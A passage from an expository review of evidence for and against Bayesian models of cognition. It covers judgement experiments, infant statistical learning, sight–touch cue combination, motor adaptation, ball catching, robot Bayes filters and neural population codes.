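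Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They argue that an experiment can refute a particular model but not a framework for building models. Neural networks are also a framework in this sense, and their designers have just as much freedom to choose an architecture, a learning rule and training data. In a Bayesian model the corresponding choices are at least explicit. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues add that most Bayesian models are claims about the problem people are solving, and they doubt that anyone believes the mind must literally store priors and multiply them by likelihoods.

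In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis said they had never claimed that Bayesian models were more flexible than others, only that advocates wrongly presented them as less flexible. They pointed to several prominent papers that do seem to make claims about mechanism. If the mechanism isn't Bayesian, they asked, what does a detailed account of the optimal solution add to an ordinary theory of how people solve the problem adequately? They agreed that a Bayesian model would make an important contribution if it correctly predicted something rival models did not, but thought this rarely happened.

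Their complaint about flexibility is strongest where modellers needed a different assumption for each task, as with the cards. It is much weaker for the question about cakes, because the researchers measured the prior separately. Neither side thinks a good fit establishes that people calculate with Bayes' rule, so they disagree less about mechanism than they seem to.

### Answers that match the posterior

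Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* (2011), identified a problem that affects even models that fit well. Suppose a model gives three hypotheses posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and an experimenter asks people which one is true. If everyone has this posterior and wants to be right, everyone should choose the third. In most experiments, however, people's choices split about 30%, 30% and 40%, and researchers count this match in the model's favour.

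In one study, young children heard about an animal that got itchy spots every day. Each time, it had felt scared and had also encountered a different physical cause. The researchers compared the share of children who blamed fear with the probability a Bayesian would assign to it. But the Bayesian model describes one child's beliefs and doesn't predict that children will differ in their answers.

Matching the posterior also lowers accuracy. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always bets on heads wins 70% of the bets. Someone who bets on heads 70% of the time and on tails 30% wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. It would be odd for a mind to do the difficult work of calculating a posterior and then fail to do something as easy as picking the largest number.

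Eberhardt and Danks conclude that four claims can't all be true: that people update by Bayes' rule, that they choose the best option given their beliefs, that experiments succeed in giving them the same priors and goals, and that their answers match the posterior. If people's priors differed despite the experimenters' efforts, perfect Bayesians would give a range of answers, but there is no general reason for that range to match the posterior. Matching can be a good strategy for animals competing for food, because it keeps them from all going to the same place, but people in these experiments lose nothing when someone else gives the same answer.

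The sampling account instead drops the claim that people choose the best option, since they act on only one or a few draws from the posterior. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, argue that this can be the best policy when thinking takes time. Suppose one of two answers has a posterior probability of 0.7. A single draw gives the correct answer 58% of the time, and the majority of three draws gives it only 61% of the time. If each draw takes a second and the rest of the decision takes ten, a person gets about 3.2 answers right per minute with one draw and 2.8 with three. Three draws yield more correct answers per minute only if the rest of the decision takes more than about 33 seconds. This assumes that a quick answer frees up time for another decision, which is often true in life but less often in a laboratory.

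The account also predicts how one person's answers should be related. In the number game, after people see only the number 60, the hypotheses that include 55 have a total probability of one third, and those same hypotheses include 35. If each person draws one hypothesis and uses it to answer every question, a third of people will accept both numbers. If people decide about each number separately, with a one in three chance of accepting it, only a ninth will accept both. Exact Bayesians who gave the more probable answer to each question would accept neither.

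Vul and colleagues describe an analysis of data from more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. On average, their answers followed a Bayesian model almost perfectly. But each person's answers to seven test objects looked much more as if that person had adopted one or a few rules and stuck to them. This pattern is better evidence for sampling than the group average is, because random errors on separate questions would not have produced it.

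Vul and colleagues also quote an objection from Mozer and his co-authors, who would have accepted a model that needs 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account, but saw one that needs only two as a different theory. I think it matters more where the samples come from. The mind has to produce hypotheses in roughly the right proportions, but the sampling account doesn't require it to use Bayes' rule to do so. According to *I was of three minds, / Like a tree* (2011), a commentary on Eberhardt and Danks's paper, ordinary learning from reward can also produce choices in those proportions.

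### Learning from mere exposure

Infants can't rate probabilities or choose between hypotheses, so experimenters measure how long they listen. According to Aslin and Saffran (2025), researchers had long assumed that children learn much of their language through exposure, but did not know what kinds of pattern infants could track. *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* reports an experiment in which babies heard an unbroken stream of syllables, part of which was roughly "pabikugolatudaropitibudo". The babies later listened longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary, such as "tudaro", than to words such as "golatu", presumably because the words had become familiar.

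This result alone doesn't show which statistic the babies used. Any of three words could follow "golatu", so "tudaro" occurred only about a third as often as "golatu", and babies who only remembered common three-syllable sequences would have passed the test. In 1998 the same researchers ruled this out in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*. They made some words more common than others, so that the words in the test occurred as often as the sequences that straddled two words. The babies still told them apart. The remaining difference was in the transitional probabilities, meaning how likely each syllable was given the one before it.

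A learner can estimate a transitional probability with little more than counting, by dividing the number of times "go" was followed by "la" by the number of times "go" occurred. In *Bayesian learning of visual chunks by human observers*, Gergő Orbán and colleagues (2008) tested whether counting pairs is enough to explain how adults group shapes. People watched scenes containing several abstract shapes, some of which tended to appear together, and later judged which combinations looked familiar. Orbán and colleagues compared an associative model, which learned how often shapes appeared in pairs, with a Bayesian model, which compared complete inventories of possible groups. The Bayesian model favours the simplest inventory that explains the scenes because, as in the number game, a hypothesis that allows more possibilities gives less probability to each one.

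A learner who counts only how often pairs of shapes appear together can miss a pattern entirely. Suppose that in one series each scene contains A alone, B alone, C alone or all three shapes, equally often. In another series each scene contains A and B, A and C, B and C, or no shapes, again equally often. In both series each shape appears in half the scenes and each pair in a quarter, but all three shapes appear together only in the first.

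In their main experiment, Orbán and colleagues arranged the scenes so that pair counts held no useful information. People still performed well above chance, as the Bayesian model had predicted and the associative model had not. This is the kind of successful new prediction that Bowers and Davis asked for. It is strong evidence against pair counting, but that is a very simple form of statistical learning. The experiment doesn't rule out learning like that of a network with hidden units, which can also learn combinations of three or more shapes by reducing its errors.

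### Networks that start from a Bayesian model

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) built models in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they trained a transformer with 30 million weights to imitate a Bayesian model on artificial tasks, as with prior-data fitted networks. In the second, they trained the network further on people's answers and kept the version that best predicted a separate set of answers. During this stage the network could depart from the original prior and likelihood, and even from Bayes' rule.

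The researchers distilled Tenenbaum's model of the number game into a neural network using 100,000 artificial tasks. The network's predictions correlated with the model's at 0.997. They then tuned the network on people's yes-or-no answers about 178 sets of example numbers and tested it on 51 new sets. The table compares each model's probability of answering yes with the proportion of people who did.

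| Model | Correlation with people | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (distilled, then tuned) | 0.81 | 0.153 |
| Bayesian, with prior and likelihood refitted | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Bayesian, with prior refitted | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Original Bayesian | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network, distilled only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network, human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 |

A correlation of 0.66 means the original model accounted for about 44% of the variation, compared with 91% in Tenenbaum's experiment. The two datasets aren't strictly comparable, since Tenenbaum's participants gave ratings, but his small selection of examples may have suited the model unusually well. For sets in the new data such as 66 and 78, the original model favours "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by about ten to one, because there are only 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers. People mostly overlooked the multiples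 of 6, and the hybrid learned to give "even numbers" much more weight.

Refitting the Bayesian model with a separate prior probability for each hypothesis barely improved the fit. Also giving each hypothesis its own arbitrary likelihood achieved about four fifths of the hybrid's improvement in log loss, so most of that improvement was possible without abandoning Bayes' rule. But this version has more than half a million adjustable numbers, so Bowers and Davis could fairly say that its success is weak evidence about whether people are Bayesian.

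Lake and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more tasks. In one, people used labelled examples to work out what an invented word meant, such as "the largest blue object in the set". In another, younger and older adults sorted objects that varied in shape, colour and size. In the last, people learned an invented language of instructions for arranging coloured circles. The next table shows how much higher each alternative's log loss was than the hybrid's when predicting new human answers. The losses use natural logarithms. Because the number of answers varied, only figures in the same row are comparable.

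| Task | Bayesian model | Distilled only | Human answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 3,175 | 3,278 | 3,307 |
| Logical rules | 9,600 | 7,826 | 37,503 |
| Sorting objects | 294 | 340 | 664 |
| Invented instructions | Not tested | 123 | 1,310 |

Tuning made the networks more like people without necessarily making them better at the task. On logical rules, the hybrid and the distilled network were both correct 69% of the time, but the hybrid favoured simpler rules, as people did. In the instruction task, about 81% of people's answers followed the intended rules. Assuming that each word stood for exactly one colour accounted for 24% of people's errors, 10% of the distilled network's and 44% of the hybrid's, so the hybrid had acquired this bias, but more strongly than people have it.

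Networks trained only on human answers had the highest log loss in every task, though in the number game their root-mean-square error was lower than the original Bayesian model's. They probably did poorly because they had too little data. In the instruction task, for example, the tuning data came from just 166 people. Lake and colleagues note that networks can learn to predict human choices directly when thousands of problems are available. Others have tuned language models on human data without a Bayesian stage. So a network seems to need a lot of knowledge before it can learn from a few human answers, and a Bayesian model is one effective source of that knowledge.

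Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths applied distillation to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They defined a prior over artificial languages and trained a network on many languages drawn from it. This training built the prior into the network's starting weights, which gradient descent then adjusted for each new language. Lake and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learn each new concept in context. Like a Bayesian model, McCoy and Griffiths's network could learn formal patterns from a few examples. It could also learn aspects of English grammar from a large body of ordinary sentences, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian model.

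The network learns each language by reducing its errors, and it learns quickly because of the state it starts from. Rapid learning from few examples, long cited in support of Bayesian theories, is therefore much better evidence that a learner has strong expectations than that it updates them by Bayes' rule.

### From fit to mechanism

Lake and colleagues suggest that a model of development should begin with plausible innate structure and learn from something like video from a child's head-mounted camera. They don't claim that children start out as near-Bayesians and then drift away. Their results show that the original Bayesian models missed regular features of people's answers. It is harder to determine whether people depart from the models' priors or from Bayes' rule itself. To interpret the tuned networks, the researchers described each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of the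 Bayesian model's hypotheses. They acknowledge that this method could miss new hypotheses or a change in the logic of inference.

Very different models can also fit human choices about equally well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports on 14 language models tuned on 10.7 million human choices from 160 experiments. The models had between 135 million and 14 billion weights, but size made little difference to how well they predicted the choices of new participants in the same experiments, and some of the smaller ones matched a model with 70 billion weights. According to the paper, these models do not specify a mechanism. They are useful for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, and therefore how much a theory could improve.

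The patterns in each person's answers test theories of mechanism better than average answers, which are only a weak test, as the sampling account showed. Response times and the effects of brain damage could narrow the possibilities further. Bowers and Davis note that Bayesian models usually make no predictions about either, and they quote leading Bayesian modellers who agree. Such data can test a Bayesian theory only if the theory also specifies an algorithm.

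## Perception and movement in people and robots

In most experiments on judgement, people sit still and give answers, but much of what minds do is move a body around. Theories of embodied cognition start there. Embodied cognition here means thinking as the control of a body in a world, where acting changes what the senses pick up. For example, someone who can't tell which of two branches is nearer can move her head, and the nearer one will shift more across her view.

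Researchers disagree about whether embodied cognition is compatible with the Bayesian account of the brain. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) presents the two as rivals. But *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* (Harris, O'Malley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the philosopher Andy Clark combines an emphasis on the body with the idea that the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Experiments on perception and movement are a good source of evidence because researchers can measure how unreliable each sense is and then calculate what a Bayesian would do.

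### Combining sight and touch

A person who looks at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb has two estimates of its height. Suppose the errors of sight have a standard deviation of 1 mm and those of touch 2 mm. If the errors are Gaussian and independent and the prior is flat, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average, in which each sense counts in proportion to one over its variance:

weight of sight = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8

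The combined estimate gives sight a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2. If the ridge looks 57 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the combined estimate is 56 mm. Its standard deviation is 0.89 mm, compared with about 1 mm for sight alone, so adding touch improves the estimate even though touch is less precise.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known test of this formula in 2002. Four people judged which of two ridges was taller. Motorised devices simulated the feel of a ridge about 55 mm tall by pushing back against the finger and thumb, and a three-dimensional display of dots showed the ridge. Ernst and Banks first measured the smallest height difference that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch, and rose from 4% to 20% for sight as they added noise to the dots. According to the formula, this added noise should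 reduce the weight given to sight from about 0.82 to about 0.15.

The experimenters then made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by up to 6 mm, but nobody noticed. With clear dots, people judged the ridge to be nearly as tall as it looked, and with the noisiest dots, nearly as tall as it felt. The weights they gave to sight and touch were close to those predicted, and they detected smaller differences in height with both senses than with either alone. The predictions came from separate measurements, so the complaint that Bayesian modellers choose their assumptions after seeing the results mostly doesn't apply here. The noise also changed at random from trial to trial and nobody received feedback, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second that each ridge was present.

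People could weight sight and touch by their reliability without calculating any variances. Ernst and Banks suggested a simpler mechanism, in which each neuron responds most to a preferred height and a noisy image spreads activity over many neurons. Multiplying the activity of the visual neurons by that of the touch neurons, height by height, gives a peak nearer to the height indicated by the sense with the sharper response. This would weight the two senses correctly without any neuron representing the weights.

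Later experiments have extended the result. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* (2014) found that people adjust the weights when a tool changes how well the hand can feel size. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, tested two cues that both come from touch. Someone who holds a disk by its edge can judge its size from the distance between finger and thumb and from how the curved edge dents the skin. People combined the two cues as the formula predicts, rather than relying on the better cue or taking a simple average.

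The formula doesn't always fit the data. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, had people enclose objects on a screen with cursors that they moved by hand. Signals from the hand influenced how large the objects looked. When the image became less reliable, this influence changed in the direction the formula predicts, but the strength of the influence differed systematically from the prediction. According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019), many studies have found that people give one sense too much weight.

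### Learning what to expect

In cue combination with a flat prior, the prior has no effect on the estimate. Körding and Wolpert's *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004) tested whether people could learn a new prior and use it to guide a movement. Ten people reached 20 cm to a target with a finger they couldn't see. A cursor represented the finger, but the computer shifted it sideways by a different amount on each reach. The shifts averaged 1 cm to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second, either sharp or blurred to one of two degrees. On some reaches it didn't appear at all.

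After 1,000 practice reaches, people pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target when they saw no cursor, so they had learned the average shift. When they saw the cursor, they compromised between the shift they saw and the average, and relied more on the average when the cursor was blurrier. Körding and Wolpert used the size of this compromise to estimate the visual error in each view. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule.

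| View of the cursor | Visual error (standard deviation) | Weight on the average shift | Best estimate after seeing a 2 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.36 cm | 0.34 | 1.66 cm |
| Blurred | 0.67 cm | 0.64 | 1.36 cm |
| Very blurred | 0.80 cm | 0.72 | 1.28 cm |

This is weaker evidence than Ernst and Banks's, because the visual errors are estimated from the same behaviour the model is meant to explain. Körding and Wolpert acknowledge that showing optimal performance would require measuring visual uncertainty separately. But the model also predicts that people will be on target at every level of blur when the shift is exactly 1 cm, and they were. Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main findings.

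People could in principle have learned the right response by trial and error, without a prior. Across all reaches where someone sees a sharp cursor shifted by 2 cm, the true shift averages 1.66 cm. A learner who corrected her aim a little after each error would end up compensating by about that much, by the same argument from lowest loss.

Körding and Wolpert had anticipated this problem, and showed people where the cursor ended up only on the reaches with a sharp view. If people had simply learned a rule for turning a seen shift into a correction, they would have had to learn it on those reaches and apply it unchanged to the blurred ones. The compromise would then have been the same at every level of blur, and it wasn't. So people weren't using a rule learned during the experiment from the cursor's position alone, but they may have arrived with a habit of trusting blurry things less, which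 error correction could have produced over many years.

Their evidence for more complicated priors is weaker on this point. In a second experiment, the shifts clustered around two values 4 cm apart, and people's corrections followed the curved pattern that Bayes' rule predicts for such a prior. But here people saw the cursor's final position on every reach, and the halfway view always had the same blur, so they could have learned the same curve from their errors. In a companion paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Human Sensorimotor Processing*, Körding and Wolpert report that the average error fell from 1.97 to 0.84 cm during 4,000 reaches over two days. People mostly ignored the cursor at first and only later behaved as if they expected two clusters. Another group, whose shifts formed three clusters, learned only some features of the distribution.

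The priors people learn can also depend on the movements they make. According to *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors* (2026), people who respond to two sets of time intervals with the same keypress at first learn a single prior that blends the two sets, and may need about 1,000 trials to separate them. If they press a key for one set and speak for the other, they learn two priors quickly.

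### Tests of transfer

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed a way to tell whether someone is using Bayesian inference or has learned the right response to each situation. The experimenter trains people with one prior and some levels of sensory noise, then introduces a new level. A Bayesian who knows the prior and can judge the new noise will adjust at once. Someone relying on a table of learned responses has no entry for the new level and needs more feedback to learn one.

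In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), 26 people searched for a hidden octopus. Black octopuses appeared around one place on the screen and white ones around another, with different spreads. Eight dots scattered around the octopus gave a clue to its position. The scatter was low or medium for the first 900 trials, after which some trials had a wider scatter. For the more spread-out octopus, the ideal weight on the dots fell from about 0.85 with medium scatter to 0.58 with wide scatter. For the other octopus, it fell from 0.47 to 0.18.

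People did not give the widest scatter significantly less weight than the medium one. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told people that the two octopuses' positions varied by different amounts, and these people relied less on the new dots, though still far more than they should have. Transfer wasn't the only difficulty, because the weights remained too high when all three levels of scatter were present from the start. Kiryakova and colleagues also describe an earlier, simpler experiment, with one prior at a time, in which people immediately adjusted to a new combination of prior and noise.

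A person may misjudge how variable things are and still combine her judgements correctly. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *Are we really Bayesian?*, where people had to find a coin in a pond from five splashes around it. After each person's training trials, the researchers estimated her apparent prior and noise and used them to predict how her behaviour would change. In the transfer trials, people no longer saw where the coin had been. The transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted change, so a Bayesian scores 1 and someone who doesn't adjust at all scores 0.

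In the first experiment, people had seen the splash pattern before, but with a different prior, and their average scores were around 0.5. In the second, the pattern was new. When its scatter lay between two that people had trained on, the median score was 0.85, and 0.84 in a repeat with new participants. When its scatter lay outside the trained range, the medians were 0.35 and 0.40. A Bayesian with a correct model of the task should do equally well inside and outside that range.

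A table of memorised responses doesn't explain these results well either, and Lin and colleagues found that a Bayesian model fitted better than three alternatives, including a learned linear rule and a model that relied on remembered examples. They suggest that people learn a shortcut from what they see to an approximate posterior, which works well only within the range of their experience. A neural network trained on many examples would behave similarly. The generic networks in Orhan and Ma's study, for instance, came close to optimal on tasks of this kind after simple error correction. Transfer tests can thus distinguish a Bayesian from a learner who memorises responses, but they can hardly distinguish a Bayesian from a learner who has learned a smooth function of the evidence and its reliability. Extrapolation far beyond the training range is a better test, and people did worst on it.

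### Suboptimal perception

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) presents evidence against optimal perception from eight classes of task. People misplace the threshold they use to decide between two answers, and let it drift. They trade speed against accuracy badly, their confidence doesn't match their accuracy, and they give some cues the wrong weights.

Averages can hide individual biases. Groups of people who judge whether a pattern tilts left or right usually show little overall bias. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who had each completed four sessions of 480 trials, and found a significant bias towards one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. Each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day, but some people favoured left and others right, so the group as a whole looked close to optimal.

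Many of these findings depart from a model that assumes sensory noise is Gaussian, people adopt the experimenter's prior and goals, and they choose the best response. For example, people tend to repeat their previous answers, which is a mistake when a computer draws the trials at random. But objects usually stay the same from one moment to the next, and a Bayesian who brought that expectation into the laboratory would make the same mistake. Rahnev and Denison advise researchers to stop arguing about optimality and build models that specify the likelihood, prior, costs and decision rule, each of which can be wrong separately.

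Some departures from optimal inference are harder to explain by a reasonable prior. Expectations should matter most when the evidence is weak. *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency effect* (2025) supports the direction of this prediction. People's estimates moved more towards the usual values when they relied on the less reliable sense, which was hearing in a spatial task and vision in a timing task. But in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), people strayed further from the optimal use of base rates as the image became fainter, and autistic people did so to the same degree as the comparison group. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) found across four experiments that most of the sensory information is lost before the decision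 when there are more than two possible answers.

A direct comparison of rules is more informative than a verdict of suboptimal. Zhou, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, showed eight people two horizontal line segments on either side of a vertical bar. People judged whether the segments belonged to the same straight line. The segments appeared at different distances from the centre of gaze, where vision is less precise. A Bayesian would accept a larger apparent gap in height when vision is poor, because the gap might be due to visual error. Zhou and colleagues compared this Bayesian with two simpler observers. One accepted any gap below a fixed limit. The other used a limit that rose in a straight line with visual noise:

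limit = constant + slope × (standard deviation of visual noise)

The straight-line rule predicted people's answers best and the fixed limit worst. The order stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues measured each person's visual noise in a separate task, so the result doesn't depend on adjusting the noise to fit the answers. People took account of their uncertainty, but apparently without computing a posterior. An experiment that compared only the Bayesian rule and the fixed limit would have counted as support for Bayes.

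Researchers in some fields still rarely test Bayesian theories against rivals. Harris and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments on sport and exercise, from returning a tennis serve to facing a penalty kick, and judged that 18 supported predictive or Bayesian theories. None gave clear evidence against these theories, which they regard as a warning sign. Few of the experiments tested a rival explanation, such as that people rely on the most recent or most noticeable information. One that did found that Bayesian learning models explained where people looked in a virtual game of squash better than associative models did. A Bayesian model can also fit behaviour well without showing how the brain produces it. *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference* (2026) found that behaviour was consistent with Bayesian inference but responses in one brain area were not.

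### Adapting movements after errors

People who put on distorting goggles miss their targets at first and then improve, which psychologists call motor adaptation. The standard model is a delta rule with some forgetting.

Spontaneous recovery shows that one such rule is not enough. A robotic handle pushes people's hands to one side for many reaches, and they learn to push back. The handle then briefly pushes the other way, until their learned correction is back to zero. If it next holds the hand on a straight path, so that people can't make errors, they start pushing against the first force again. In 2006 Maurice Smith, Ali Ghazizadeh and Reza Shadmehr explained this with two error-correcting processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and another that does both slowly. For example, if the slow process still contributes 0.6 of the original correction when the fast one has reached −0.6,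 they add up to zero. As the fast part fades, the old correction reappears.

In 2021, James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert proposed a Bayesian explanation in which people store a separate memory for each context, such as a heavy or a light tool. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each context, including one never met before, and these probabilities determine which memories guide the movement and how much each memory changes after an error. During spontaneous recovery, people have no errors that would show them which force is present, so their belief drifts back towards the context they have met most often. People can therefore appear to learn when their memories are unchanged and only their belief about the context has changed.

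This theory made the new prediction that people who briefly feel the first force again should quickly become confident that the first context has returned and keep pushing against that force. If the two error-correcting processes explained the learning instead, the effect of so few reaches should soon fade. Heald and colleagues ran the experiment and found that the recovery lasted. They also confirmed that the effect of a single error depends on how probable its context is.

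In the same year, Alkis Hadjiosif, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith asked what an error changes in the learner. On the traditional view, the brain has a model that predicts the results of its commands, corrects the model after an error, and then uses it to plan the next movement. On the alternative view, the error directly adjusts the policy, which is the mapping from a goal to a command. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, but not when the learner sees the movement mirrored. Suppose the target is straight ahead and the hand goes 2 degrees to the left, so the mirrored cursor goes 2 degrees to the right. A learner who corrected a predictive model would discover the reversal. A learner who directly adjusted the policy would respond to the rightward error by moving further left, which makes the error worse. If each correction is a tenth of the error, the error will grow from 2 to 2.2 and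 then 2.42 degrees.

In three experiments with 47 people, unconscious adaptation to mirror reversal made errors larger, in the pattern expected if adaptation adjusts the policy directly. A system that inferred the cause of its errors from the evidence shouldn't keep making them worse. But a Bayesian system could do so if it gave mirror reversal almost no prior probability, which would be reasonable outside the laboratory.

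The two theories could be combined, with inference selecting the context and errors adjusting the policy stored for it. Later results support parts of each. In 2022 Guy Avraham and colleagues paired sounds or lights with visual errors, and the signals came to influence people's movements, much as a bell came to make Pavlov's dogs salivate. Signals that appeared together shared this influence, as theories of associative learning predict from a simple delta rule. Heald and colleagues' theory also lets people use such signals, but as evidence about the context. In 2024 Zhaoran Zhang and colleagues argued that unconscious adaptation works by correcting an error that the brain estimates through Bayesian cue combination. They measured how visual uncertainty grows with the size of the distortion, and used this to explain why adaptation stops increasing when the distortion is large.

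### Catching a ball

Ecological psychology, founded by James Gibson, holds that the changing pattern of light reaching a moving animal often contains the information the animal needs to act, so the animal doesn't have to infer hidden facts about the world. Dynamical theories similarly describe behaviour as the joint motion of brain, body and surroundings. The standard example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder could estimate the ball's speed and direction, predict where it will land and run there. In a Bayesian account, the fielder would do this with a prior over flights and a posterior over landing places.

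In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an easier way. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball fly towards the fielder at horizontal speed u, landing after time T. At time t its height is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is standing at the landing place, the ball is still u(T − t) away. Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up:

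tangent of the angle = gt / 2u

When a fielder is standing where a fly ball will land, the ball's image rises at a constant rate. If the fielder is too close in, the image rises faster and faster, and the ball will go overhead. If the fielder is too far back, the rise slows. So the fielder can run backwards when the image speeds up and forwards when it slows down, and will reach the landing point without knowing in advance where it is. Air resistance changes the ball's path, but the rule can still work because the fielder keeps correcting.

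In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the steady-image rule with experienced players in virtual reality. They altered the flight of some balls in mid-air, so that running to a predicted landing place and keeping the ball's image steady would require different movements. The players' running fitted the rule.

The catching rule has no prior, likelihood or posterior, which makes it a better counterexample to the claim that minds use Bayesian mechanisms than an error would be. It works because the catcher can move while watching the ball. It is less decisive against the claim that people behave as if they were doing Bayesian inference. In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best way for an uncertain catcher to move and found that the familiar catching rules emerge when the catcher has time to keep watching the ball. With less time or slower reactions, the best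 policy is to predict where the ball will go. This fits a result described by Harris and colleagues, in which people returning serves in virtual tennis looked ahead towards the opponent's preferred spot. The bias was stronger for fast balls, which leave little time for correction.

### Robots with explicit and learned beliefs

Researchers can read a robot's program. Many robots track their position with a Bayes filter. When the robot moves, the filter shifts its probabilities for where the robot is and spreads them out to allow for slipping wheels. When a sensor reading arrives, the filter updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule.

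In a simple example, a robot is somewhere in a circular corridor with five places, numbered 1 to 5, and doors at places 1 and 2. Its sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 when there is one and 0.2 when there isn't. At first, the robot has a probability of 0.2 of being at each place.

| Place | After reporting a door | After moving one place on | After reporting a door again |
|---|---|---|---|
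| 1 (door) | 0.364 | 0.091 | 0.154 |
| 2 (door) | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.364 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.038 |

A robot that detects one door, moves, and detects another may not be able to tell from either sensor reading which door it is at, but it can work this out by also taking into account how far it moved. In 1997 a robot called Rhino used a Bayesian filter, which combines sensor readings and movement in this way, to guide visitors around a museum in Bonn.

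For a single quantity with Gaussian errors, the Bayes filter becomes the Kalman filter, a delta rule whose step depends on uncertainty. If the prediction has a variance of 4 and the sensor a variance of 1, the step is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the sensor reading. A Bayes filter is Bayesian in the strongest sense, but engineers must supply the possible states, the sensor's error rates and a model of how the robot moves, which is manageable for a robot in a corridor but very hard for a robot hand folding a shirt.

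The alternative, called end-to-end learning, is to train one network to turn sensor readings into motor commands, by imitating people or by trial and error. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It computed movements from current camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction. A controller that works only from its current input can't accumulate evidence as a Bayes filter does, but it can still do well if the useful information stays in view or the robot can look again.

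Controllers with a memory could learn to do their own filtering. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using simulations in which the cube's size, the friction and other properties varied. A separate network estimated the cube's position from camera images. The controller adapted to each new setting with its weights fixed, and researchers could predict from its memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The controller had apparently learned to infer some of the properties that an engineer would have set up a Bayes filter to estimate.

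In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues used rewards to train blind simulated agents, which sensed only their own movement, to reach given locations in unfamiliar buildings. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time, largely by following walls. The researchers could reconstruct rough maps of the buildings from the agents' memories. When they gave one agent's memory to a second agent starting from the same place, the second took a shorter route, so agents could also use the information in the memory.

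In 2022, Gaspard Lambrechts, Adrien Bolland and Damien Ernst compared the memory of neural networks with the posterior from a Bayes filter. They used simulated problems simple enough for the filter to compute the correct posterior, or a close approximation. They trained the networks to predict future reward and measured how much information the memory contained about the posterior. This information increased during training, and networks with more of it earned more reward. When the researchers added variables that didn't affect the reward, information about their posterior fell during training, whereas a Bayes filter would have kept tracking those variables until an engineer removed them.

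## Recordings from animal and human brains

Neuroscientists have to work out from recordings of neurons whether a brain represents priors, likelihoods and posteriors, or only estimates that it has adjusted after each error. An engineer who gives a robot a Bayes filter doesn't have this problem, because the engineer already knows which numbers in the robot's memory are the posterior.

### Population codes and sampling codes

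Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) describes a 2006 theory by Wei Ji Ma and colleagues in which this variability is part of how the brain encodes probabilities.

Each neuron in such a population code responds most to a preferred value, such as a particular height, and less to values further away. Suppose the spikes are independent and random, and each neuron's response falls off around its preferred height in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The likelihood for the true height is then also a bell curve. Its centre is the average preferred height, counting each neuron once per spike, and its standard deviation is

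10 mm / √(total number of spikes)

For the ridge that looks 57 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, 100 spikes from visual neurons give a standard deviation of 1 mm, and 25 spikes from touch neurons give 2 mm. Another group of neurons that adds these inputs will fire 125 spikes centred on 56 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.89 mm, which is exactly the Bayesian combination. Adding is enough because the spike counts determine the logarithm of the likelihood, and adding logarithms multiplies the likelihoods.

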